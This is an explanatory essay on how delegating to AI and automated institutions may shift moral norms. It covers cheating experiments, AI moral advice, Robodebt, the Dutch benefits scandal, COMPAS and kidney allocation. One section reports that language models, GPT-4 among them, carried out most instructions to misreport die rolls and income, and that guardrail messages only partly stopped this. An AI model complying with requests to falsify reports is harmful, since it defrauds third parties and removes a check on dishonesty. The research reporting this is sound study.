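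Results from different decades don't show a simple decline either. Niszczota and Antoniou point out that in a 2003 study of the Ultimatum Game, people reacted worse to low offers from humans than from computers, while a 2025 study found them more likely to reject low offers from an AI. People may have become less tolerant of unfair machines, perhaps because they now think an AI can treat them badly, whereas a computer in 2003 seemed to have no intentions. But the machines and the experiments also changed between the two studies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of familiarity.

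Asking the same people the same questions every year would give stronger evidence than comparing people who use AI every day with people who never do, because those who dislike AI are less likely to use it. In the study of the clothing company, participants with a better opinion of AI also expected more ethical results from it, but the study doesn't show how they formed that opinion. Niszczota and Antoniou's ratings would make a good starting point, since their instructions are easy to repeat and a smaller penalty for an equal split would be easy to see. Researchers would have to keep the description of the machine fixed and ask participants what they imagined when they read it.

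*The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader set of measurements, based on earlier research into human relationships. That research asked Americans how far relationships such as those between siblings, friends, or boss and employee should involve care, fair exchange, authority and sex. Respondents thought siblings, for instance, should care for each other a great deal but not keep track of who owes what. The answers predicted how harshly other people judged particular acts, such as ignoring a friend's distress or refusing a boss's reasonable order. Reinecke and colleagues want to ask the same questions about AI systems that act as assistants, teachers or companions.

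People may begin to expect humans in some relationships to act more like AI. Someone used to an AI companion that answers at any hour and never needs comforting might come to find her friends unreliable or demanding. Surveys that asked only about machines would miss this change, so researchers would need to ask the same questions about friends, teachers and bosses.

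## Does delegating to machines change how people act and judge?

Using a machine may change how a person acts and thinks, which is a separate question from how people judge machines. A manager who hands lending decisions to software may ask it to do things she would never do to an applicant herself. A loan officer who reads its recommendations every day may come to think differently about who deserves a loan. Researchers have looked for both effects, mostly in experiments that last less than an hour.

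### Reporting a die roll through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when a machine acts for them. Most used a standard test of honesty, in which a participant sees a die roll, reports the number and earns that many cents. Earlier research found that behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices. In these experiments, every participant saw the same ten on-screen rolls, which added up to 35. Honest reporting therefore earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

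In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Some of those who used the program wrote rules stating which number it should report for each possible roll. Others trained it by choosing one of three sets of example reports: one honest, one sometimes exaggerated and one all sixes. The rest gave it a goal by turning a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

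| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| Through explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through training examples | about 50% |
| Through a goal on a dial | about 15% |

In a second study with 801 participants, delegation was optional. About half of those who could delegate did so, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study. People who wanted to cheat may have been more eager to delegate, but that can't explain the first study's results, because participants there were randomly assigned to delegate or not.

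The figure for the dial needs some care because only the first of the seven settings counted as honest, so moving the dial one notch towards profit made someone a partial cheat. Participants don't seem to have chosen settings at random, although random choice would have put about 14% of them on the honest one, which is close to the actual result. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants cheated as much as they could, whereas only a sixth would have done so by chance. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

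### Why a vague instruction makes cheating easier

Köbis and colleagues explain the results by people's reluctance to see themselves, or have others see them, as dishonest. This reluctance often leads people to pass up a profitable lie. Someone who cheats by writing rules has to tell the program to report a one as a six, which is about as blatant as telling the lie herself. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to mention a false report. The program can raise her profit only by misreporting, but she can tell herself that she left the details to the machine.

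She can do this without rejecting the norm of honesty. Like the Ik, who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help, she has avoided a situation in which the norm plainly applies.

The explanation fits the differences between the three methods, but it doesn't explain why a quarter of the participants who wrote rules cheated, compared with about one in twenty of those who reported for themselves. Rules offer little deniability, and Köbis and colleagues had not expected this result. Perhaps people find it easier to have a machine lie for them than to lie themselves, even when they have to spell out the lie. The researchers also asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions, but found no clear pattern. The evidence that the form of the instruction matters is therefore much stronger than the evidence about why.

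A bank manager would probably refuse to write a rule that says "turn down people who have been ill", but she might well tell the software to minimise defaults. If the software learns that applicants with two missed payments default more often, it will refuse the woman with the van, and nobody at the bank will have decided to hold her illness against her. The manager may not have been trying to avoid that decision, since people also set goals because they don't know which rule would work best. The researchers in the die-roll task knew what an honest report looked like, but an auditor at the bank would find it much harder to tell whether the manager gave a vague goal to avoid the decision or for an innocent reason.

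### Agents who refuse and agents who comply

People now give most instructions to AI systems in ordinary language. In the third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for a human agent and for a machine agent. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, while independent raters put the figure at 40%. Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

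Human agents, though, were much less likely than the language model GPT-4 to follow instructions to cheat. Another 975 people carried out the instructions and could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the instruction's author wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that both the human agents and GPT-4 followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When told to cheat as much as possible, 42% of the human agents complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4. The gap remained when the researchers gave humans the instructions meant for machines and vice versa.

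The fourth study replaced the die with a tax. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out 26% of the fully dishonest instructions and GPT-4 carried out 61%. This time people asked for slightly more cheating from machines. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%.

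If the die-roll rates applied to 100 managers who each told an assistant to falsify a report, human assistants would produce about 42 false reports and GPT-4 about 93. The managers would be equally dishonest in both cases, but many human assistants would refuse. An organisation that replaces those assistants with machines loses a check on dishonesty that it may not have known it had.

Köbis and colleagues then tested three messages meant to make the models refuse. One was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, another stated that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third forbade misreporting die rolls under any circumstances. They put each message either in the system's background instructions or at the end of the user's own. Without a message, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude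 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98%. GPT-4 mostly refused after any of the messages. The other three models mostly complied unless the ban came at the end of the user's instructions.

That safeguard is hard to rely on, because a user who wants to cheat won't add it and a developer can't write a separate ban for every task. But all four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models behave. GPT-4's different response also suggests that compliance depends on how developers build a model.

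### Moral advice from a chatbot

People in the die-roll studies already knew what was honest, but a machine could also influence what people think is right. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel et al., 2023) found that an early version of ChatGPT gave different advice on the same issue, which a reliable adviser must not do. The advice influenced users anyway, and they underestimated how much.

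Later research suggests that people don't have to trust a machine for its advice to affect them. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice. Labelling advice as AI-generated may not reduce its influence much. Rotterdam School of Management reports a study in which people who knew that unethical advice came from AI behaved no differently from people who didn't know.

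Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared the influence of a machine with that of a group. They adapted the method of the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s tested whether people would go along with a group that gave obviously wrong answers. In Russia, 165 participants answered 18 moral dilemmas similar to the runaway train. A control group answered without influence. A second group heard six other people on a video call, all working for the researchers, give the same answer each time. A third heard answers from a robotic voice that they believed was an AI, and a fourth heard the voice add a sentence or two of moral reasoning. In 12 of the dilemmas, the people or the voice gave answers that went against common moral opinion.

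Venerina and colleagues measured conformity on an index where lower scores mean more conformity. Participants who heard only the AI's answers scored 1.56, those who also heard its reasons scored 1.23, and those who faced a human majority scored 1.12. The last two scores did not differ significantly. Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the human-majority group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's reasons. The researchers conclude that people went along with the human majority in public, while the AI's reasons changed their judgement.

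This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Participants had little reason to fear a machine's disapproval, so their spoken and written answers would probably have matched whether or not it had persuaded them. The written answers came straight after the spoken ones, so they don't show what people believed a week later. The crowd also gave no reasons, which makes it hard to compare a reasoning machine with reasoning people. The paper's index is also confusing because closeness to the control group's answers counts as conformity, even though the voices were supposed to contradict those answers.

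A larger experiment casts doubt on the importance of reasons. In *Justification optional*, 1,269 people received advice about a moral dilemma, with or without a justification, and followed it equally readily either way. This was also true when they believed the advice came from a human. The study was preregistered and had nearly eight times as many participants, so it deserves more weight on this point.

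Advice may also change how people argue more than what they decide. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, had 217 students discuss how to program a driverless car. Some worked in groups of three people, and others in pairs with an AI teammate that posed as a human. A supportive AI teammate led students to back up and qualify their claims more often, and a contrarian one modestly widened the range of values they discussed. But the students' final choices depended mainly on their initial views.

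People's attitudes to AI advice seem to change more easily. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (2026) describes an experiment that Christian Terwiesch and two colleagues at the Wharton School began in 2023. The experiment compared ChatGPT's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Participants who didn't know the source preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time, and Terwiesch himself stopped reading the column. In a further study, people who were reluctant to take ethical advice from a chatbot became more accepting once they saw how good the advice was.

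So some of the aversion to moral machines comes from never having seen their advice, and may not last. But participants changed their opinion of an adviser, not of any moral question, and the advice they preferred wasn't necessarily right. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Appiah himself attributed the result to the AI being persuasive and having found a "cultural average". If he is right, people who often consult it may gradually move towards what most people already think.

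Users' moral judgments may also shift together when a model changes. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. It also raises the possibility that a model picks up a moral leaning from its users and then reinforces that leaning in them through its advice.

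### Skill after the machine is gone

People who rely on machines for moral decisions might also get worse at making them, as Vallor feared. None of these experiments measured this moral deskilling. To measure it, researchers would have to test people's unaided moral judgement before and after a long period of working with a machine, and compare the changes with those in similar people who had worked without one.

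The nearest measured case comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres. The 19 doctors in the study, all experienced, had begun to use AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

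If the AI caused the whole drop, the doctors were missing adenomas in about six of every 100 patients they examined without it. But nobody assigned the AI at random, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. Trials that plan the comparison in advance can deal with some of these problems. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial, with doctors at different levels of experience. Experience matters here because beginners may never acquire a skill that experienced doctors have and could lose.

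The Polish study bears on moral judgement only by analogy. A laboratory can confirm an adenoma, but no test can confirm that a loan officer was right to excuse two missed payments. Spotting a growth also depends heavily on attention, so the doctors may have become less watchful without losing any skill. And they kept performing colonoscopies, with and without AI, whereas a loan officer whose bank automates its decisions may stop meeting applicants altogether. With even less practice, his skill might fade faster, but the colonoscopy figures can't show whether it does.

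### When the mix of people changes

Delegation could change a society's morality even if no individual's values or skills changed. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) use a mathematical model to show how this might happen. Players meet in random pairs, and each lets an AI act for them in a game much like Bicchieri's. In the paper's numerical example, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing.

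Some players are selfish and care only about the money they earn. The others are conditional cooperators, who also get satisfaction worth 3 when both players cooperate. Nobody can see which type another player is. If the other player cooperates, a conditional cooperator gets 6 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the other player defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. She therefore cooperates only if there is at least an even chance that the other player will.

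Suppose 40% of players are conditional cooperators. That is too few, so without AI everyone defects and earns 1. Each player now chooses between an unrestricted AI, which can cooperate or defect, and a "moral AI", which can only cooperate. Both players can see which AI the other has chosen. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI knows it will cooperate, so she cooperates too, while a selfish player takes advantage of it by defecting.

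In the model's equilibrium, 28 of the 40 conditional cooperators choose the moral AI and 12 keep the unrestricted one. No selfish player chooses the moral AI, because it would prevent him from cheating. With this split, a conditional cooperator averages 2.4 with either AI. With the moral AI, she gets 6 from each of the 40 conditional cooperators and nothing from the 60 selfish players. With the unrestricted AI, she gets 6 from each of the 28 users of the moral AI and 1 from each of the other 72 players.

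Conditional cooperators earn an average of 1.31 in money, and selfish players earn 2.12. Everyone earns more than the 1 they would have earned without moral AI, but selfish players gain the most. Ao and Wu assume, as is standard in this kind of model, that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time. The table repeats the calculation for progressively smaller shares of conditional cooperators.

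| Conditional cooperators in every 100 players | Users of moral AI | Average earnings of a conditional cooperator | Average earnings of a selfish player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28 | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30 | 16 | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| about 17 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The process stops when conditional cooperators have fallen from 40% of players to one in six. By then nobody uses moral AI, the cooperation it produced has ended, and everyone defects and earns 1 again. Without moral AI, the share would have stayed at 40%, because both types earn the same when everyone defects.

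No player in the model becomes more selfish. The conditional cooperators who remain at the end have the same preferences as those at the beginning, but there are fewer of them. Ao and Wu distinguish this decline from an erosion of moral preferences within a person. Researchers who questioned only the same people every year would find no change in anyone's values. They would see the decline only if they also drew a new sample from the whole population each time.

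The result depends on what players can see and do. If they could see each other's AI only half the time, moral AI would be less useful, and the decline in conditional cooperators would stop earlier, with a third of players still in that group. If a moral AI occasionally let its user defect, the decline would go slightly further, because the chance to defect would make moral AI more attractive. Letting players refuse to deal with each other makes the largest difference. Selfish players and conditional cooperators may then both choose moral AI and turn away anyone who doesn't, and since everyone earns 3, the share of conditional cooperators stops falling. But the model also allows outcomes in which selfish players still do better.

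The model shows that this decline could happen, but there are good reasons to doubt that it will happen in this form. The model's moral AI cooperates even with an opponent who is bound to cheat, and an engineer could build one that cooperates only with other moral AIs. People also get their values from parents, friends and religion, not only from what benefits them materially. Cooperative people tend to seek each other out, which Ao and Wu identify in their review of earlier models as a way for cooperative preferences to survive. The model also doesn't specify how long the decline takes. If it took generations, the technology would have changed many times before anyone could observe the result.

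### Delegation that increased cooperation

Some experiments found that people behave better when they act through machines. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) gave each member of a six-person group 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a member could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that everyone would lose it all. The group could reach the target if everyone paid 2 units each round, but each member was better off if the others paid more.

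When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each person chose one of five ready-made programs to play for them, 13 of 15 groups reached it, and when they set up a program themselves, 7 of 8 did. There were so few groups that two more successes among those that played for themselves would have removed most of the difference. Participants wrongly expected the programs to contribute less than people.

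Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that a program works as a commitment. Once it starts, its owner can't give in to temptation or stop paying because she feels others have let her down. Moral AI also commits conditional cooperators in Ao and Wu's model, but there a selfish opponent gains by exploiting the commitment. In the group game, a member can also save money by letting others pay, but if too many do so, the whole group will probably lose what it has saved.

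Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe work by de Melo in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed a machine than when they dealt with others directly. But they were just as fair when they only had to state in advance what they would do in every possible situation. The benefit may therefore come from planning ahead rather than from the machine itself.

Planning ahead can't be enough, however, because the people who turned the dial towards profit also chose in advance. The tasks gave people different things to plan for. In the die-roll task, participants could gain only a dishonest profit from the program, and the dial let them ask for it without saying so explicitly. In the group game, a program could help prevent a loss for everyone. In negotiations, where one side's gain is often the other's loss, several studies found that people design agents that are more selfish. *Social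 physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes members of both research teams, still lists whether delegation makes people more or less cooperative and honest as an open question.

### From one session to a lasting norm

Han and colleagues also ask how to connect short experiments with long-term change. A dial lowered honesty in the die-roll task from 95% to 15%, but there is no reason to think that the participants left as less honest people. Without the dial the next day, most participants might have reported their rolls truthfully again. A laboratory experiment can show that a way of delegating changes what people do while they are using it. That change in behavior could do great harm if millions of people delegated this way every day, but it wouldn't mean that the norm of honesty had weakened.

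By Bicchieri's account, the norm of honest reporting would weaken if people's expectations of each other changed. Someone who turns the dial towards profit may assume that most others do the same. If she comes to believe that hardly anyone reports honestly, and that nobody minds, she may start to cheat even when she reports for herself.

Researchers could test this by having one group delegate such a task for several months while another group did it by hand. Everyone would then report their own rolls, guess how many of the others had been honest, and have a chance to earn a bonus by correctly predicting how the others would rate a false report. If both groups were equally honest, delegation would only have given people an easier way to cheat. If the group that had delegated cheated more and also expected more cheating and less disapproval from others, that would be good evidence that the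 norm had begun to weaken.

Such a test would also have to account for who chooses whether to delegate. After trying all the options, 74% of participants in Köbis and colleagues' third and fourth studies said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. An employee whose firm has already installed the software usually can't make that choice.

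## Do automated institutions drop moral considerations?

Welfare offices, courts and transplant services have used automated decisions for years, and official inquiries have examined some of them closely. The inquiries' findings help show whether efficiency displaces moral considerations in practice, and how much software contributes to this.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government tried to recover money it believed it had overpaid to welfare recipients, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. According to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Department of Human Services devised the scheme and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure. It covered payments from the 2010–11 financial year onward.

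Benefit amounts depended on what the recipient earned each fortnight, but tax office records usually gave only a total for a longer period. Robodebt relied on "income averaging", which spreads a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$13,000 in all. For the other 13 fortnights of the year, she has no work, claims a benefit and correctly reports no earnings. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 across all 26 fortnights at A$500 each, so she seems to have hidden A$500 each time she claimed. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), she appears to have been overpaid A$200 in each fortnight she claimed. The software calculates a debt of A$2,600, though she owes nothing.

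The calculation would be right for someone who really earned A$500 every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who advised the commission, explains in The Conversation that many recipients don't have steady earnings. Students are one example, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

A clerk could make the same error by dividing 13,000 by 26, but software made it easy to repeat. According to passages of the commission's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, officials had already reviewed about 20,000 files with a discrepancy for each year, and had probably found most of the overpayments that way. Robodebt then raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, or roughly A$4,000 each. An official with the woman's file might have asked her employer when she worked. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights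 automation risk* quotes the commission's conclusion that removing "the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

However, people chose the method and kept using it. The scheme continued despite several outside inquiries and repeated rulings against averaging by members of an administrative tribunal, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Like the clerk who unblocked Allen's credit card, the tribunal could correct one person's case, but the rule stayed the same.

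Official findings from 2026 also concern people rather than software. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people referred by the royal commission. BTW Media reports that the NACC found serious corrupt conduct by two former officials and no corrupt conduct by the other four. These findings are not criminal convictions, and the NACC (2026) investigated only specific events and did not re-examine the whole scheme.

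Much of this fits the displacement mechanism. Averaged income was a proxy for actual income, the government built the scheme around expected savings, and recipients who objected might have to find payslips from years earlier. But Robodebt wasn't efficient. Ministers and officials had pursued a forecast of savings, which is easier to produce than the savings themselves. The prime minister's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, calling the scheme a costly failure in economic as well as human terms. A second class-action settlement, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026, includes A$475 million in additional compensation.

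There is also little sign that Australians stopped believing a government should prove a debt before collecting it. The tribunal still applied that norm, and Holmes called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* notes that many people recognised Robodebt's flaws but didn't challenge its output, and suggests that discomfort with uncertainty made them trust the system. Some officials may instead have known that their superiors wanted the money. Under either explanation, people still held the belief but it no longer determined what they did, which is close to what critics of efficiency mean by displacement.

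### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that parents had to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes for the smallest mistakes. Social workers took more than 1,600 children from affected families.

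Suppose a parent receives €8,000 towards a year of childcare and must add €1,000 of her own, but pays only €900. A repayment in proportion to her mistake might be a hundred euros or a few hundred. Under an all-or-nothing rule, she must repay all €8,000, eighty times what she failed to pay.

The tax office could have applied such a rule without software, but software helped determine who faced it. A risk model selected applications for closer checks, which officials did by hand. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model's use of nationality was unlawful. Selecting files at random would have reduced the burden on people without Dutch nationality, but the rule would still have ruined the parents it caught. Far fewer families would have lost their homes if the office had asked for proportionate repayments, even if it had kept the discriminatory model.

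Parliamentary inquiries put most of the blame on people and laws. Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that the first inquiry concluded ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) reports that a later inquiry found government services had come to see social security less as a way to help people and more as something to protect from fraud. Stricter laws led agencies to treat innocent mistakes more harshly. Budget cuts and digitisation also made it harder for people who struggled with forms to get help. Some of the harm from automation may therefore have come from online forms rather than the risk model, because a clerk who helps a parent fill in a form can prevent a mistake that the parent would later have to pay for.

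The meaning of "fraud" changed too. The National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, told the later inquiry that the government used the word for anyone who made a misstep, even someone who hadn't understood the rules (NL Times, *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal*, 2023). The meaning of "dead" changed in a similar way after the invention of the ventilator. Officials could keep believing that only fraudsters deserve harsh treatment while they counted more and more people as fraudsters.

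The case is strong evidence that an institution can disregard mercy and proportion, but weaker evidence that automation causes this. Human review gave no protection because the reviewing officials and judges accepted the same harsh rule.

The government has since had to decide whom to compensate. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) repeats a newspaper report, based on seven unnamed sources and internal documents, that at least 20,000 parents received compensation though they weren't really victims. If each got €30,000, those payments would total at least €600 million. The report needs confirmation, but some error of this kind is hard to avoid, because a government that pays quickly will pay some people who don't qualify, and checking every application would make real victims wait.

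### A moral choice inside a formula

Anyone who sorts people into two groups has to balance these two kinds of mistake, and a formula makes the balance easier to see. The best-known example is COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that it was biased against black defendants, because among people who did not reoffend, it had rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because about the same share of the people rated high-risk in each group went on to reoffend.

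Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that a tool generally can't satisfy both standards when the two groups reoffend at different rates. The proof uses four quantities:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high-risk.
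- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly rates (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them as high-risk. For every correct high-risk rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. With a PPV of 0.7, for instance, seven correct ratings come with three false ones. Multiplying these two expressions gives the number of false alarms. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels out:

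FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different *p*, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool's high-risk ratings are never wrong. The table applies the equation to two groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
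| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 350 | 210 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 150 | 90 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

A non-reoffender in group A is more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk as one in group B. A court could try to remove this difference, but each way of doing so makes something else worse. It could raise group B's false positive rate to 30% and leave its false negative rate unchanged. The tool would then rate 210 non-reoffenders in group B as high-risk, 120 more than before and as many as the reoffenders it correctly identifies there. A high-risk rating would mean a 50% chance of reoffending in group B but 70% in group A. Or the court could lower group A's false positive rate to 13% while keeping the share of reoffenders among people rated high-risk at 70%. The tool would then miss 70% of group A's reoffenders.

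In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the tool's positive predictive value and false negative rate were the same for both groups, the equation would give black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The real gap was larger, partly because the tool missed a smaller share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white defendants.

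The equation doesn't show which standard a court should prefer. Someone who cares most about what a judge can infer from a rating will want equal PPV, while someone who cares most about defendants who would not reoffend will want equal false positive rates. Chouldechova writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and that a score's effect depends on how it is used. If a high-risk rating led to help with housing or addiction instead of a longer sentence, a false alarm might benefit the defendant. The base rates are also open to question, because courts can only count offences that come to light. If the police watch one group more closely, its recorded rate will be higher even if its members behave no worse.

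The equation applies to people as well as software. A judge who trusts her instincts also has a false positive rate for each group, but nobody can calculate it unless she records a prediction for every defendant. COMPAS recorded its predictions, so outsiders could measure its errors and argue about which ones mattered. Formalising the decision exposed a moral choice that already existed. But the public argument began only after journalists had analysed the scores, which the county was already using.

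### A kidney formula argued over for ten years

In one US case, people had that argument before the software went into use. More than 100,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, and for over 30 years a national computer system has matched them with kidneys from dead donors. David Robinson, who studies the governance of algorithms, described the system's latest major redesign in a talk at the research institute Data & Society and in his book *Voices in the Code*.

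In the early 1960s, Belding Scribner, a doctor in Washington State, had four dialysis machines and far more patients than he could treat. Doctors decided who was medically eligible, and a committee of laypeople chose among the eligible patients without a formula. The committee seems to have favoured men with incomes and families to support. Robinson thinks much about this process was objectionable, but he admires the honesty of treating the choice as a moral one that didn't belong to doctors alone.

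By the early 2000s, the national kidney allocation system often gave young patients old kidneys that would wear out and old patients young kidneys that would outlast them. The first proposal for a new formula was to save as many years of life as possible. At a public meeting in Dallas in 2007, Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, objected that this would punish him for looking after himself, because the longer he kept his own kidneys working, the older he would be when he needed a new one and the lower he would rank. Analysts had simulated the proposal and found that it would triple the share of transplants going to people in their twenties and cut the share going to people over 50 by about half, and the committees dropped it.

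A second proposal reserved the best 20% of kidneys for the patients likely to live longest and matched the rest by age, which kept each group's overall chance of a transplant the same. Critics considered the age-matching discriminatory, and the committees rejected it too. The rules that took effect in December 2014 kept special treatment for the best kidneys but went back to allocating the others mainly by waiting time. They also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis instead of from the day a patient joined the list. This helped patients who had joined late because of poor access to health care, and the gap between racial groups in the chance of a transplant narrowed considerably.

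The formula didn't displace moral considerations here, because they were the subject of the debate. The debate also changed what the participants thought was reasonable. Robinson doesn't claim that they all agreed in the end. Some were worn down until they could accept a compromise they had helped to make, which is still more than Robodebt's recipients were offered.

Participants in the debate also hardly discussed where patients lived, though it affected their chances more than any other factor that wasn't supposed to matter. In 2017 a New York patient, Miriam Holman, sued because a lung from a nearby donor in New Jersey could go to someone further away. Less than a week later, the network replaced the zones for lungs. The debate also missed the many patients who are never scored by the formula. NYU Langone Health's *Most People Seeking a Kidney Transplant Never Reach the Waitlist* (2026)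 describes a study of 720,348 people referred by their doctors for a transplant, only 19% of whom completed the evaluation.

Another problem was a common equation for kidney function that included the patient's race. It made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, so some of them joined the transplant list too late. From 2023, hospitals had to find these patients and credit them with the lost time. More than 21,000 received credit, with a median of 1.7 years. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that transplants for Black candidates then rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, with no significant change for other candidates, though the early gain later tapered off. Written rules made this correction possible because hospitals could work out from a patient's records when she should have qualified. It would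 be much harder to compensate a patient who was kept off the list because a doctor had a vague sense that she was unsuitable.

### When people bypass the formula

In recent years, people have put moral considerations in the kidney system at risk by setting the formula aside. The organisations that collect organs from donors are supposed to offer each kidney to patients in the formula's order. Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025) reports that transplants outside this order rose from 342 in 2020 (2% of those from dead donors) to 2,927 in 2023 (16%). The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), reprinting a *New York Times* investigation, describes a kidney that went to a man 3,557 places down the list.

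The organisations that collect the kidneys defend skipping the list. According to their association, AOPO, transplant centres had declined each kidney rescued this way more than 200 times on average. Giving such a kidney to whoever will take it is more efficient than throwing it away, and also morally better. But the share of kidneys discarded rose between 2020 and 2023, when one might expect it to fall if skipping the list mainly rescued kidneys that would otherwise go to waste. The number of hard-to-place kidneys may also have grown in those years, so the rise doesn't settle whether the defence is right.

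*Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* gives another part of the explanation. Regulators had begun to hold the collecting organisations accountable for how many of the organs they collected were transplanted, and changes to the allocation system had made the logistics harder. A kidney deteriorates while an organisation works through a long list, so an organisation with a target has a reason to skip ahead. This looks very like the displacement that critics of efficiency fear, except that people with a target were departing from the fair order that the software followed.

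### Asking a language model who gets the kidney

A hospital could ask a language model which patient should get a kidney. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini et al., 2025) gave nine models the same hypothetical choices that people had faced in earlier experiments. Each choice was between two patients who needed the same kidney and differed in traits such as age, drinking habits and number of dependents.

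When one patient was better placed in every respect, the models chose as people did, but their choices differed from people's when the traits conflicted. People generally gave more weight to age than to drinking, but might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had also had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. These four models used the other traits only to break ties.

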